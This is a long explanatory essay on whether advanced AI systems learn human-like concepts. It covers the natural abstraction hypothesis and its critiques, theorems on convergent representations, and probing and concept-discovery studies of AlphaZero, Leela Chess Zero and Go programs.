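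The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is the one most likely to fail for systems beyond human level. A system that outperforms people presumably does so in part by predicting things they can't. The theorem still applies to any parts of the world where their predictions agree, and Wentworth and Lorell think this explains why some old scientific concepts survive new theories. Newton's physics predicts the motion of most everyday objects correctly, so a physicist who uses general relativity can still understand its concepts. But where the stronger system predicts better than people do, the theorem doesn't guarantee that human concepts can be found in it.

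### The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner

In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner examined the research programme before the translation theorem took its current form. They supported its aims and turned two of Wentworth's informal arguments into full proofs. They also distinguished the idea that many minds learn similar abstractions from the idea that "redundant information" is the right mathematical description of them, since either could be true without the other.

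Their most serious objection, which also applies to the 2025 theorem, is that information theory measures what someone could work out with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers believe some functions are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If a network stored a concept scrambled with one of these functions, it would hold all the original information, but nobody could extract it in practice. Discussions of natural abstractions usually assume that shared concepts would be recognisable, or at least easy to translate, and the mathematics doesn't yet support that. Wentworth agreed with this criticism.

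They also object that the results depend on how one divides the world into parts. Imagine two particles on a line that are always either both to the left of zero or both to the right. If the parts are the two positions, each reveals which side the particles are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass reveals the side, so that information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physics favours one division, because things mainly affect their neighbours in space and time, so it makes little sense to mix variables from distant places. The critics were not convinced, because centres of mass are an ordinary way to describe scattered particles. Real minds may in any case divide the world differently because they have different senses.

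Another objection was that the theorems available in 2023 mostly described what happens at infinite distance, while the concepts people care about matter at moderate distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing next to the machine but not in another galaxy. This objection is weaker now because the 2025 theorem applies to two definite parts of the world and quantifies the error.

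Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried about the lack of experiments. Almost two years earlier, Wentworth had announced a project to test what he called an empirical claim. He answered that he had run some small tests on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he wanted the right definitions before attempting larger tests. He also conceded that he had overstated how much the early theorems proved. The field is small, with between one and ten full-time researchers according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* page.

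Other researchers have tested for convergence without using the theory, and found a limited amount of it in neural networks. Chan, Lang and Jenner mention an experiment in which researchers trained small networks on a type of algebra problem. The networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order. Algebra is about as free of human culture as a task can be, so if a problem's structure were always enough to determine the concepts learned, one would expect these networks to have learned the same ones.

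### Unique or merely useful

One of Wentworth's early readers distinguished a strong and a weaker version of the hypothesis. In the strong version, each situation has a unique set of natural abstractions that any capable mind will find. In the weaker version, the number of useful abstractions is limited, but different minds may settle on different ones.

Human history is hard to reconcile with the strong version. Traditional Pacific navigators tracked their progress between two islands by imagining a third island off to one side and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this. Some thought the third island was a refuge in case of trouble, although it sometimes didn't exist. The navigators found it extremely hard to understand what a chart drawn from above was meant to show. People with the same kind of brain had used different abstractions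 to navigate the same ocean successfully.

Wentworth's position lies between the two versions. He doesn't expect every mind to use every natural abstraction, since people who have never seen snow have no need for a concept of it. But he claims they would recognise snow as a distinct kind of thing as soon as they saw it, and wouldn't form a concept slightly different from ours. The navigators fit this fairly well, because outsiders did eventually learn their system.

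He expects the same of AI. A system may have concepts that are new to people, but people should be able to learn them, at least until the system has so much computing power that some of its concepts no longer fit in a human brain. This is close to Olah's hope that people can learn alien abstractions with effort, and it gives a reason the effort might eventually fail. Even then, people could refer to a concept without holding all of it in mind. The DNA that oak trees share is far too long for anyone to memorise, but biologists can talk about it, measure it and use it to make predictions.

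The weaker version may be enough for AI safety. If an AI system's many useful abstractions include the human ones, developers could look for those and build on them. They would need a reliable way to tell human concepts from similar ones, which they wouldn't need if the strong version were true.

Wentworth originally put the probability at about 70% that the hypothesis is true and that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He later raised this to at least 85%. He is less sure about human values themselves, because they vary so much between cultures. These are personal judgements, and other researchers disagree sharply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, expects a very capable AI to think in concepts quite unlike ours.

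### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

The natural latents argument starts from the structure of the world, while a separate argument starts from the difficulty of the task. A network that only has to tell day from night could use the brightness of a photograph, the colour of the sky or the length of the shadows, but one that has to name thousands of kinds of object has far fewer options. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins called this the contravariance principle in 2024, because the range of possible solutions shrinks as the task gets harder.

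Yamins and Nayebi turned the principle into theorems in August 2026. Their theorem about individual units assumes that the networks already match up to a linear map, so it does not explain why they would match. Their other main result, the zippering theorem, addresses this. It applies to minimal networks, in which, roughly, no unit duplicates what the others in its layer do. Suppose two such networks match up to a linear map at their last layer. The layer before it must match as well, because any important difference there would normally carry forward to the last layer. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn.

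Yamins and Nayebi prove that the exceptions make up a vanishingly small share of possible weight settings. Whether training steers networks towards those exceptions is an open question. In practice, two networks match only approximately, and the error can grow with each layer back towards the input. If it could double at every layer, ten layers might multiply it by about 1,000, so the guarantee may be weak for the early layers of a deep network.

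The theorems partly answer the objection about scrambled concepts. Nayebi had shown earlier in 2026 that two minimal systems with near-perfect performance on the same tasks must have representations that can be translated into each other, but the translation could have been too complicated to be useful. The zippering theorem shows that, for common network designs, the translation is linear and therefore easy to find and apply. This result requires much stronger assumptions than Wentworth and Lorell's.

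Minimality is the most doubtful of them, because engineers routinely build networks with far more weights than a task seems to need. Yamins and Nayebi answer that a network can have many spare weights and still use most of the units in a layer. They point out that language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests the extra capacity is being used. This is a reasonable guess, and researchers could check it by removing units until performance drops. Yamins and Nayebi also cite experiments on recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. In those experiments, harder tasks made the internal dynamics of separately trained networks more alike, even though their weights became more different.

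All of this concerns systems that solve the same task. Yamins and Nayebi expect much less agreement between systems that learn about the same world through different tasks, which is the situation the Platonic representation hypothesis describes. People and image classifiers share some tasks, so we should expect some match between them. But no human brain is trained to predict the next token of a trillion-word collection, or to play Go at a level no person has reached. The theory implies that as tasks get harder than people can manage, the systems able to do them should resemble one another more. It gives no reason to expect those systems to resemble people, since people can't do the tasks.

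## Why might the match break down above human level?

Olah expected networks' concepts to become less human once the networks had outgrown the concepts people use. The theories of convergence allow for this but don't predict it. Other arguments do predict that the match will break down, based on the limits of human brains, the history of science, or the data that networks learn from. These arguments differ on where it should break down and which concepts should be affected.

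### Concepts that fit a human brain

Human concepts may suit human limitations. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) lists three: people have little time to learn, a single brain to think with, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. A person gets well under a million hours of experience in a lifetime. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion tokens, which would take a person about 5,000 years to say aloud.

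Griffiths illustrates the limit on computation with the Rubik's cube. A computer with enough power can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers need around 50, because they work through subgoals, such as completing one side, and apply a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences of moves. The human method fits in a short booklet, while the shortest solutions have so little structure that Griffiths compares them to a gigantic lookup table. A machine that follows the shortest path doesn't need the human solver's concept of a finished side.

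*Less is More* (2025) similarly argues that energy constraints keep working memory small, which gives brains a reason to favour simple, economical codes. The limit on communication probably matters too. People have to put what they know into words, so a concept that takes too long to explain is unlikely to spread. AI systems, by contrast, can directly copy what they have learned.

People's senses also limit their concepts. People have three types of colour receptor, so two surfaces that reflect quite different mixtures of light can look identical to them. A system with a sensor for fifty bands of light would tell them apart and might sort materials by differences that people can't see. It could still recover the coarser human colours, since each receptor's response is a weighted sum over the bands.

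The cube example also shows a weakness in the argument, since a lookup table uses no concepts at all, alien or human. A table may work for a closed puzzle, but the real world has far too many possible states for any machine to store an answer for each. Even a superintelligence would have to summarise, so the case for natural latents still applies to it.

A more capable mind doesn't always benefit from a finer summary. Once a gas has settled down, its temperature gives only a range of likely speeds for any one molecule. A somewhat cleverer observer can't do better, because collisions have scrambled the other information about the molecules. Only a nearly perfect simulation from the gas's starting state would help. Temperature should therefore be useful to minds across a huge range of abilities.

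Griffiths doesn't expect every AI system to escape human limits. Some have to learn from scarce data, as in cosmology, or respond quickly, as in driving. This argument implies that their concepts should stay closer to ours.

### When better theories arrive

The history of science suggests that thinkers discard some of their categories as they improve. Chemists gave up phlogiston, and physicists gave up caloric, the fluid that was supposed to carry heat. Philosophers call the general argument the pessimistic induction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains it, so many successful theories have turned out to be false that we should expect today's to be false too. If so, a system much better at science than people might discard many of our categories.

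The usual reply is that new theories preserve much of the old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* describes an example from the philosopher John Worrall about theories of light. In the nineteenth century, Augustin-Jean Fresnel explained light as vibrations in an elastic solid, the ether. James Clerk Maxwell replaced this with the electromagnetic field, but Fresnel's equations for reflection survived. Both theories imply that ordinary glass reflects about 4% of the light that hits it straight on.

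Old quantities often survive as approximations. In Einstein's theory of relativity, the energy of motion of an object with mass $m$ and speed $v$ is

$$E = mc^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}} - 1\right)$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. At low speeds this is almost exactly Newton's $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. For an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion. At half the speed of light, Newton's figure is about 19% too low.

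The theorem by Wentworth and Lorell implies that an old concept must carry over into a new theory if the concept is a natural latent between parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly, and if the new theory accounts for everything linking those parts.

These conditions seem to sort the historical cases fairly well. Caloric was supposed to be a fluid that nobody could create or destroy, yet friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues. The theory's predictions about friction were wrong, so nothing guaranteed that caloric would survive. Temperature meets the conditions, and it survived. So did the refractive index, which measures how strongly a material bends light. Two experiments on the same piece of glass each reveal it, and it explains what their results have in common.

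But the theorem guarantees nothing where the old theory failed, which is presumably where a superhuman scientist would have most to add.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay that discusses Olah's curve, suggests that the match will break down for some concepts but not others. People have replaced the physics of the ancient Greeks but still have much the same concept of a dog. There may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than to use the features people use, so the essay argues that a system that has learned the concept would have little reason to drift away from it. The essay describes alien concepts as very likely in fundamental physics and mathematics. It also suggests they will appear in specialised activities, where people invent concepts for a purpose. Nobody would have the concept of a pawn without chess, and an AI with activities of its own would presumably invent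 concepts for them.

### Where there are no answers to copy

Training on human data may keep networks' concepts close to human ones. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of a network that learns to reproduce captioned pictures. To predict an English caption, the network more or less has to interpret the picture in terms of English words. A network that groups dogs with fur coats will make mistakes when the caption is "a dog on a sofa".

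This pressure disappears when people have no answers to copy, as with an unproved theorem. Developers can still reward a system for a proof that passes a computer check, but the check doesn't depend on which concepts led to the proof. Sullivan and Koller's theorem about language drift describes a similar freedom in a model's wording.

The argument explains why a system's concepts could change, but not why they would. A system that learned the concept of a prime number from human text will probably keep it if it is still useful for proofs. The argument therefore has to be combined with one of the others, such as the claim that better concepts exist.

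A system can also outperform people without any new concepts. It might use the same methods as an expert but make fewer mistakes, or check a thousand cases while the expert checks ten. Superhuman performance alone is therefore poor evidence that a system has moved beyond human concepts.

Even while a network is being trained to imitate people, it might not learn human concepts. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that words reveal only the surface of human thought, and that the rest isn't in any dataset, so a network can't copy it directly. A network that predicts people's words extremely well might do so by working out how people think, without thinking that way itself.

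### Yudkowsky's two positions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, published his list in June 2022. In it he describes AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and says that what goes on inside GPT-3 is very likely just as strange. GPT-3 was well below human level on most tasks, so on this view AI concepts were never human-like, even in systems less capable than people.

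The features Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that the claim about language models is too strong, though the activity their method left unexplained could still contain alien concepts.

Another entry in Yudkowsky's list supports a more moderate view. He argues that training corrects a system's wrong beliefs because they lead to failed predictions. Capable systems should therefore reach much the same answers about what the world is like, though nothing comparable corrects their goals. Two systems could still make the same predictions using different concepts, but the argument counts against their thought being alien throughout.

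In a 2024 comment on a post by Wentworth, Yudkowsky wrote that he expects the match to depend on the kind of concept. It should be fair for concepts used simply to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI has distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects a worse match for concepts tied to action, such as a chair, which is something to sit on and so matters less to a system without a body. He expects the worst match for reflective concepts, which depend partly on the mind that uses them.

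Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Whether something is easy depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI might have no notion of effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. But he added that the human concept may be general enough for an AI to have a corresponding one.

He thinks human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, are both heavily reflective. Wentworth agreed about values for two reasons. Many of the things people want are states of their own minds, such as being happy or free of pain, and people also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that only wants less blue in the world has a goal that hardly refers to the robot itself.

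Lucius Bushnaq, replying to Yudkowsky, argued that an AI would need a concept of human values anyway, because it would have to predict people. Treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict what they'll do. Even values that people profess but fail to live up to would help the AI predict them, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes.

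This seems a good reply to the claim that an AI would lack the concept. What people find painful or easy depends on human minds, but human minds are part of an AI's environment, just as electrons are. The AI might still get the details wrong. Another commenter doubted that there is a single coherent thing to learn, since what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. Bushnaq himself saw little reason to expect an AI's own values to resemble its model of ours.

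It isn't clear that Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2022 and 2024. One reader pointed out the contrast between the two statements, but Yudkowsky hadn't presented the second as a correction of the first.

### Wentworth's account of the dispute

The comment was prompted by Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, which looks for one small difference in belief that would account for most of Wentworth's disagreements with Yudkowsky about AI. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for the concepts that matter most. When Wentworth imagines the hypothesis failing, he ends up about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at "maybe about 10-20%".

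Wentworth explains the idea with an extreme case, in which a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's terms would be too long to fit in the system. He thinks it is more realistic that a translation exists but is very long. The longer the translation, the more precisely someone would have to specify the concept. If picking out a concept takes $L$ yes-or-no choices, it is one of $2^L$ candidates. Twenty choices give about a million candidates, and 200 give more than $10^{60}$, many of which might look right in every test that people think of.

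Yudkowsky didn't fully accept this account. He guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at any chosen goal, even when a short translation exists. Wentworth doubted that this was the main difference, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim an AI reliably either. The two may therefore be closer on concepts than the post suggests, especially since Yudkowsky's graded view allows for natural abstractions in physics. Wentworth's percentage is a personal judgement and doesn't distinguish between kinds of concept.

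### Adding concepts and replacing them

A system can learn a new concept without giving up an old one. Chemists kept using the concept of temperature after they learned about molecules. If advanced systems mostly add concepts, human concepts will still be there for people to find, along with many that people don't recognise.

Olah's curve could decline even if stronger networks kept every human concept. Suppose a network has 1,000 features, all for human concepts, and a stronger network keeps them and adds 9,000 alien ones. The share of features that people understand falls from 100% to 10%. Tests of legibility that pick features at random, as Zimmermann and colleagues' did, would show this drop, but a researcher who looked for each human concept in turn would still find them all.

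A system might also contain the information in our concepts without using those concepts to reason. Wentworth's example is an AI that models the world as quantum fields, the basic entities of particle physics. Its model includes people and their concepts, in the sense that it simulates their brains, but it doesn't reason with concepts like "person" or "tree". To give it an instruction about trees in its own terms, someone would need to describe both the trees and the instruction as quantum fields.

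One reader objected that such a system would surely have to use human concepts to answer physics exam questions. Wentworth replied that it could simulate the examiner's reaction to each possible answer and pick the one that would get the best mark. He was playing devil's advocate, and his own expectation is closer to the reader's. Still, his example shows that a system could give the same answers as people in an odd-one-out test without thinking in human concepts.

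The extreme case is unlikely because it would take too much computation. Nobody could run a quantum simulation of an examiner in practice, and a system with any limits would do better to use a shorter description. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes the same point about a cannonball, whose path is much easier to calculate with classical mechanics than with quantum mechanics. But the essay also notes that saving computation will matter less as systems get stronger, and that some advanced concepts reduce the computation needed to solve problems. Limits on computation therefore favour short descriptions, which won't always be the ones humans use.

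Researchers could tell these cases apart with the stricter test for concepts, which is to alter a feature. If a network contains the information but doesn't reason with it, altering the feature won't change the network's conclusions as it should.

### Why human level?

Olah hypothesized that the match between neural networks' abstractions and human ones is closest at human-level ability. One objection is that two sets of concepts can be equally useful without being alike, so a system could go from worse than human to better than human without ever thinking as people do.

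If the match with human concepts rises up to human level and then falls, this makes most sense if the best concepts for a mind depend on its resources, such as memory and data. A system with human resources would then find human concepts, and one with greater resources would find others. Another explanation for the rise is that concepts such as "tree" reflect real divisions in the world, which any good learner will find. But this makes the fall harder to explain, because stronger systems should keep human concepts if they are the best available.

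Present systems already have different limits from humans, though. GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any person could read, yet it was worse than people at most tasks. If limits on data and memory shape human concepts, networks' concepts should start to diverge from ours as soon as the networks exceed those limits, which can happen well below human level. The faint pixel patterns that early image classifiers used might be an example of this divergence.

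Human match and legibility may also peak at different points. A concept that nobody has thought of yet may be easy to learn once someone explains it. Human match would then fall as soon as systems started to find new concepts, but legibility wouldn't fall until those concepts became too hard for people to learn. This may be part of why Rohin Shah put the turning point later than Olah did.

"Human level" may not be a single point. In *AN #80*, an issue of his AI safety newsletter, Shah suggests that a few underlying factors explain why people can learn so many tasks, so AI systems would overtake people on many tasks at about the same time. The match with human abstractions could then have one clear peak. The economist Robin Hanson expects intelligence to be a large collection of fairly narrow tools that developers will have to find one by one, so a system would pass human level in different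 skills at different times.

The peak in human match could be much lower and flatter if a system overtakes people in different skills at different times. For example, suppose the match in each skill is 100 at human level and falls by 10 for every step above or below it. If the system overtakes people in three skills together at step 5, its average match is 80 at step 3, 100 at step 5 and 80 at step 7. If it instead overtakes them in one skill at each of steps 3, 5 and 7, the averages are 80, 87 and 80, and its concepts are never all human-like at the same stage.

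### What would tell the views apart

The views make different predictions, some of which concern systems that already exist.

| View | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Human concepts fit human limits | Of two equally able systems, the one with less memory and data has the more human concepts |
| Better theories replace old categories | The match fails first where human theories are wrong or incomplete, and holds for things like dogs |
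| Human data keeps concepts human | Of two equally able systems, the one that learned from people's answers has the more human concepts |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | The match is poor at every level of ability |
| Yudkowsky, 2024 | Within one system, the match is worst for concepts that refer to the mind using them |
| Wentworth | People can learn a system's new concepts, until some are too big for a human brain |

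Comparing systems of equal ability is important because developers usually change several things at once. A stronger language model typically has more memory, more data and more training by trial and error than a weaker one, so if its abstractions match human ones less closely, that could support any of the first three views.

Physics may be a good place to look for concepts that differ from ours. Yudkowsky's graded view implies that AIs are most likely to share our concepts of the natural world, while *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that some of the strangest new concepts will appear in fundamental physics. Both could be right if a system keeps the concept of the electron, which already predicts extremely well, and invents unfamiliar concepts for the problems that current physics can't solve.

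## What do systems that already outperform people show?

Chess and Go programs have been better than the best human players for years, so researchers can study the concepts they have learned. Some of these programs learned without any human games, so any concepts they share with people can't come from imitation. In 2019 Olah could only speculate about the abstractions of AlphaGo Zero. Researchers have since examined its successor, AlphaZero, which taught itself chess as well as Go.

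### Human concepts in a self-taught chess network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, and the network learns to predict the moves the search selects and the results of the games. This training does not reward human-like play.

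McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network. One of them was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. They treated a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number, such as 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 of these rules and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose scoring rules were the work of human programmers. For each concept, they fitted a probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's activations $z$ at one layer:

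$$g(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

A penalty on the weights $w$ forced each probe to rely on a small share of the activations. The researchers fitted the probes to up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. They repeated this at every layer and at many points in training to see where and when each concept appeared.

Many concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In an earlier preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that a probe halfway through the network could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Other probes could detect whether a player was able to capture the opponent's queen or risked being checkmated on the next move.

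The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from the number of each kind of piece on the board. The resulting weights approached the values that beginners learn, such as 9 for a queen and 1 for a pawn. AlphaZero's estimate depended on piece values first and on subtler concepts, such as king safety, later. Kramnik saw much the same order when he studied games between early versions of AlphaZero, before he knew the other results.

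This is good evidence that the structure of a task can lead a network to human concepts without human data. But the evidence comes from probes, which can pick up something that merely accompanies a concept. The test positions also came from human games, so the match might be worse in positions that people rarely reach.

### What the probes missed

Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard or impossible to read from the network. The penalty on the weights may be partly responsible, since it discourages using many activations, and information about many pawns is probably spread over many of them. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without reference to any human concept. They couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers, which is a bigger gap than the concepts they couldn't read.

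One result looks like a small version of Olah's curve. AlphaZero's activations matched Stockfish's formula for threats more closely as AlphaZero got stronger, then less closely. Stockfish's score for the value of the pieces also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. But the network might still have contained this information in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up. Stockfish's formula for threats is also only a programmer's approximation of what players mean by a threat, and AlphaZero became much stronger than Stockfish 8. Its activations could have stopped matching the formula as closely because it got better at judging threats.

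The probes' mistakes also suggest a mundane reason for some mismatches. In the positions where a probe most overestimated White's chances compared with Stockfish's score, White could always take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish resolves such exchanges in its search, so its score for a single position doesn't need to include them. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network has to look ahead a little. A person who compared only the two programs' scores might mistake this difference in how they divide the work for a different idea of chess.

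Separate training runs of AlphaZero developed these concepts in much the same way but didn't always produce the same play. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies that experts now consider about equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while two others gave the other a probability nearly as high. Networks can apparently share concepts and still behave differently when the task favours neither behaviour.

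AlphaZero's chess openings also developed differently from those in human games. At first, AlphaZero was about equally likely to play any of the 20 possible first moves, and it narrowed them to the equivalent of about seven equally likely moves. In the earliest recorded human games, players overwhelmingly chose one first move, and their choices later spread to the equivalent of nearly four. The comparison is loose because the human records leave out most beginners' games.

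### Do deeper layers become alien?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed it for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The best probes were right about 85% of the time in early layers. By the fifteenth of the 18 layers, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is chance. They conclude that AI systems become increasingly alien as they optimise for performance.

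That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, which compared layers within a single network rather than a stronger network with a weaker one. The last layers have to turn an assessment of the position into a move, and they may no longer need to record that there is a knight outpost. Even a network that reasoned exactly as a person does would show the same drop if its last layers discarded the reasons for the move.

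They also tested the probes on Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a random order. This makes memorised openings useless but doesn't change what counts as a knight outpost. Probes fitted to ordinary chess recognised outposts 83.6% of the time in ordinary positions and 72.4% of the time in Chess960. The network also plays Chess960 much worse, at closer to amateur level. Its concept of an outpost seems to depend partly on familiar arrangements of pieces, though the size of the drop in recognition is uncertain because there were only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept.

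Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, used relatives of the sparse autoencoder to split the whole of Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, into features. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to one thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, and single neurons averaged 2.05. For a selection of features, the researchers also wrote explicit rules and checked them against the activations:

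| What the feature responds to | Share of activations that fit the rule (%) | Share of cases in which the feature is active (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100 | 100 |
| A piece that the player's own pawn can capture | 97.0 | 86.6 |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7 | 85.8 |
| Squares where the opposing queen threatens checkmate | 67.0 | 10.0 |

The low figure for checkmate threats may mean that several narrower features each represent part of the concept, as happened with San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet. The table can't show how much of the network is this easy to understand, because the researchers included only features they could interpret.

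Lin and colleagues also studied a position in which White can give checkmate in one move. Leela's network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. By altering features, they traced the low probability to a defensive consideration around one pawn, to which the network gave too much weight. A club player would understand every idea in this explanation, so the example shows that a network can use human concepts and still weigh them in a way no strong player would.

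### Looking for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the other. These differences came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training, which was therefore more likely to be advanced.

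For each position, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero's search liked best and one that it rejected. They recorded the network's activations at each step $t$ of both, $z_t^+$ for the chosen line and $z_t^-$ for the rejected one. They then looked for the simplest direction $v$ on which the chosen line always scored at least as high:

$$\min_v \; \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

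$\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. The optimisation problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two lines.

If AlphaZero chooses a slow regrouping of its pieces over a direct attack, the direction $v$ should capture something that the regrouping increases and the attack doesn't. Other positions where $v$ separates the chosen line from the rejected one become examples of the concept.

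Most of the directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter asked whether another network could learn the concept:

1. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version on less than 20% of the best moves in the example positions.
2. Train it to copy the final version's move choices on some of the examples.
3. Test it on examples it hasn't seen.
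4. Compare it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

For the concepts that the researchers kept, the examples helped more than random positions did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations, $h_1, h_2, \dots$ for human games and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ for AlphaZero's. They then compared how well the first $k$ of each could rebuild the concept:

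$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i h_i \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i a_i \Big\rVert^2$$

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept only concepts with a positive score at every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

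The novelty score depends on which positions people reach, so it is only indirect evidence of what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely get to use it because opponents avoid it.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

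| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack a knight, which tempts Black to chase the bishop away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. The pawn move weakens the protection around Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

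Players already know each part of this plan, including provoking a weakness, but the combination was new. The grandmaster who studied this concept called a related plan "not natural". Of the puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster solved none of four before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards. This is close to what Olah expected of alien concepts.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that four players is a very small sample. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the numbers of concepts that improved and declined imply a standard error of at least about 0.3 by the usual calculation. The gain would still be larger than chance alone would usually produce, but much less certain than reported.

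The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. In the experiment with networks, some student networks trained on random positions, so the researchers could separate the benefit of learning a particular concept from the benefit of seeing strong play. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may simply have realised that the puzzles called for strange-looking moves. A second group who studied ordinary AlphaZero puzzles would have helped rule this out.

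The first filter also limits what the study can show about alien concepts in general, because it kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from a few examples, and those may also be easier for people to learn. The 97.6% of directions that it discarded doesn't measure how many concepts people can't learn, since many of those directions probably weren't concepts. The result shows at most that top players can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts.

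The study partly answers Filan's complaint that nobody had learned anything about Go from looking inside a Go program. The researchers used a network's activations to decide what to teach, but the grandmasters learned from moves and never saw the vectors. The researchers also found it hard to put the concepts into words, so people may be able to learn a machine's concept before anyone can explain it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) also found that people could learn strategies a machine had discovered and apply them to new versions of a task.

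### Go

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses first-hand accounts to describe the most famous moment of the match, AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. AlphaGo placed a stone next to an opposing one in a way that players learn to use only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but it did so on the fifth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

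David Silver, who led the project, recalls that AlphaGo Zero later rediscovered the standard corner sequences that players had refined over thousands of years. As training continued, the program dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. Silver's account resembles the top of Olah's curve, in that the system first approached human practice and then moved away from it. But a sequence of moves isn't a concept, and a program might find a better sequence by calculating more accurately with familiar concepts.

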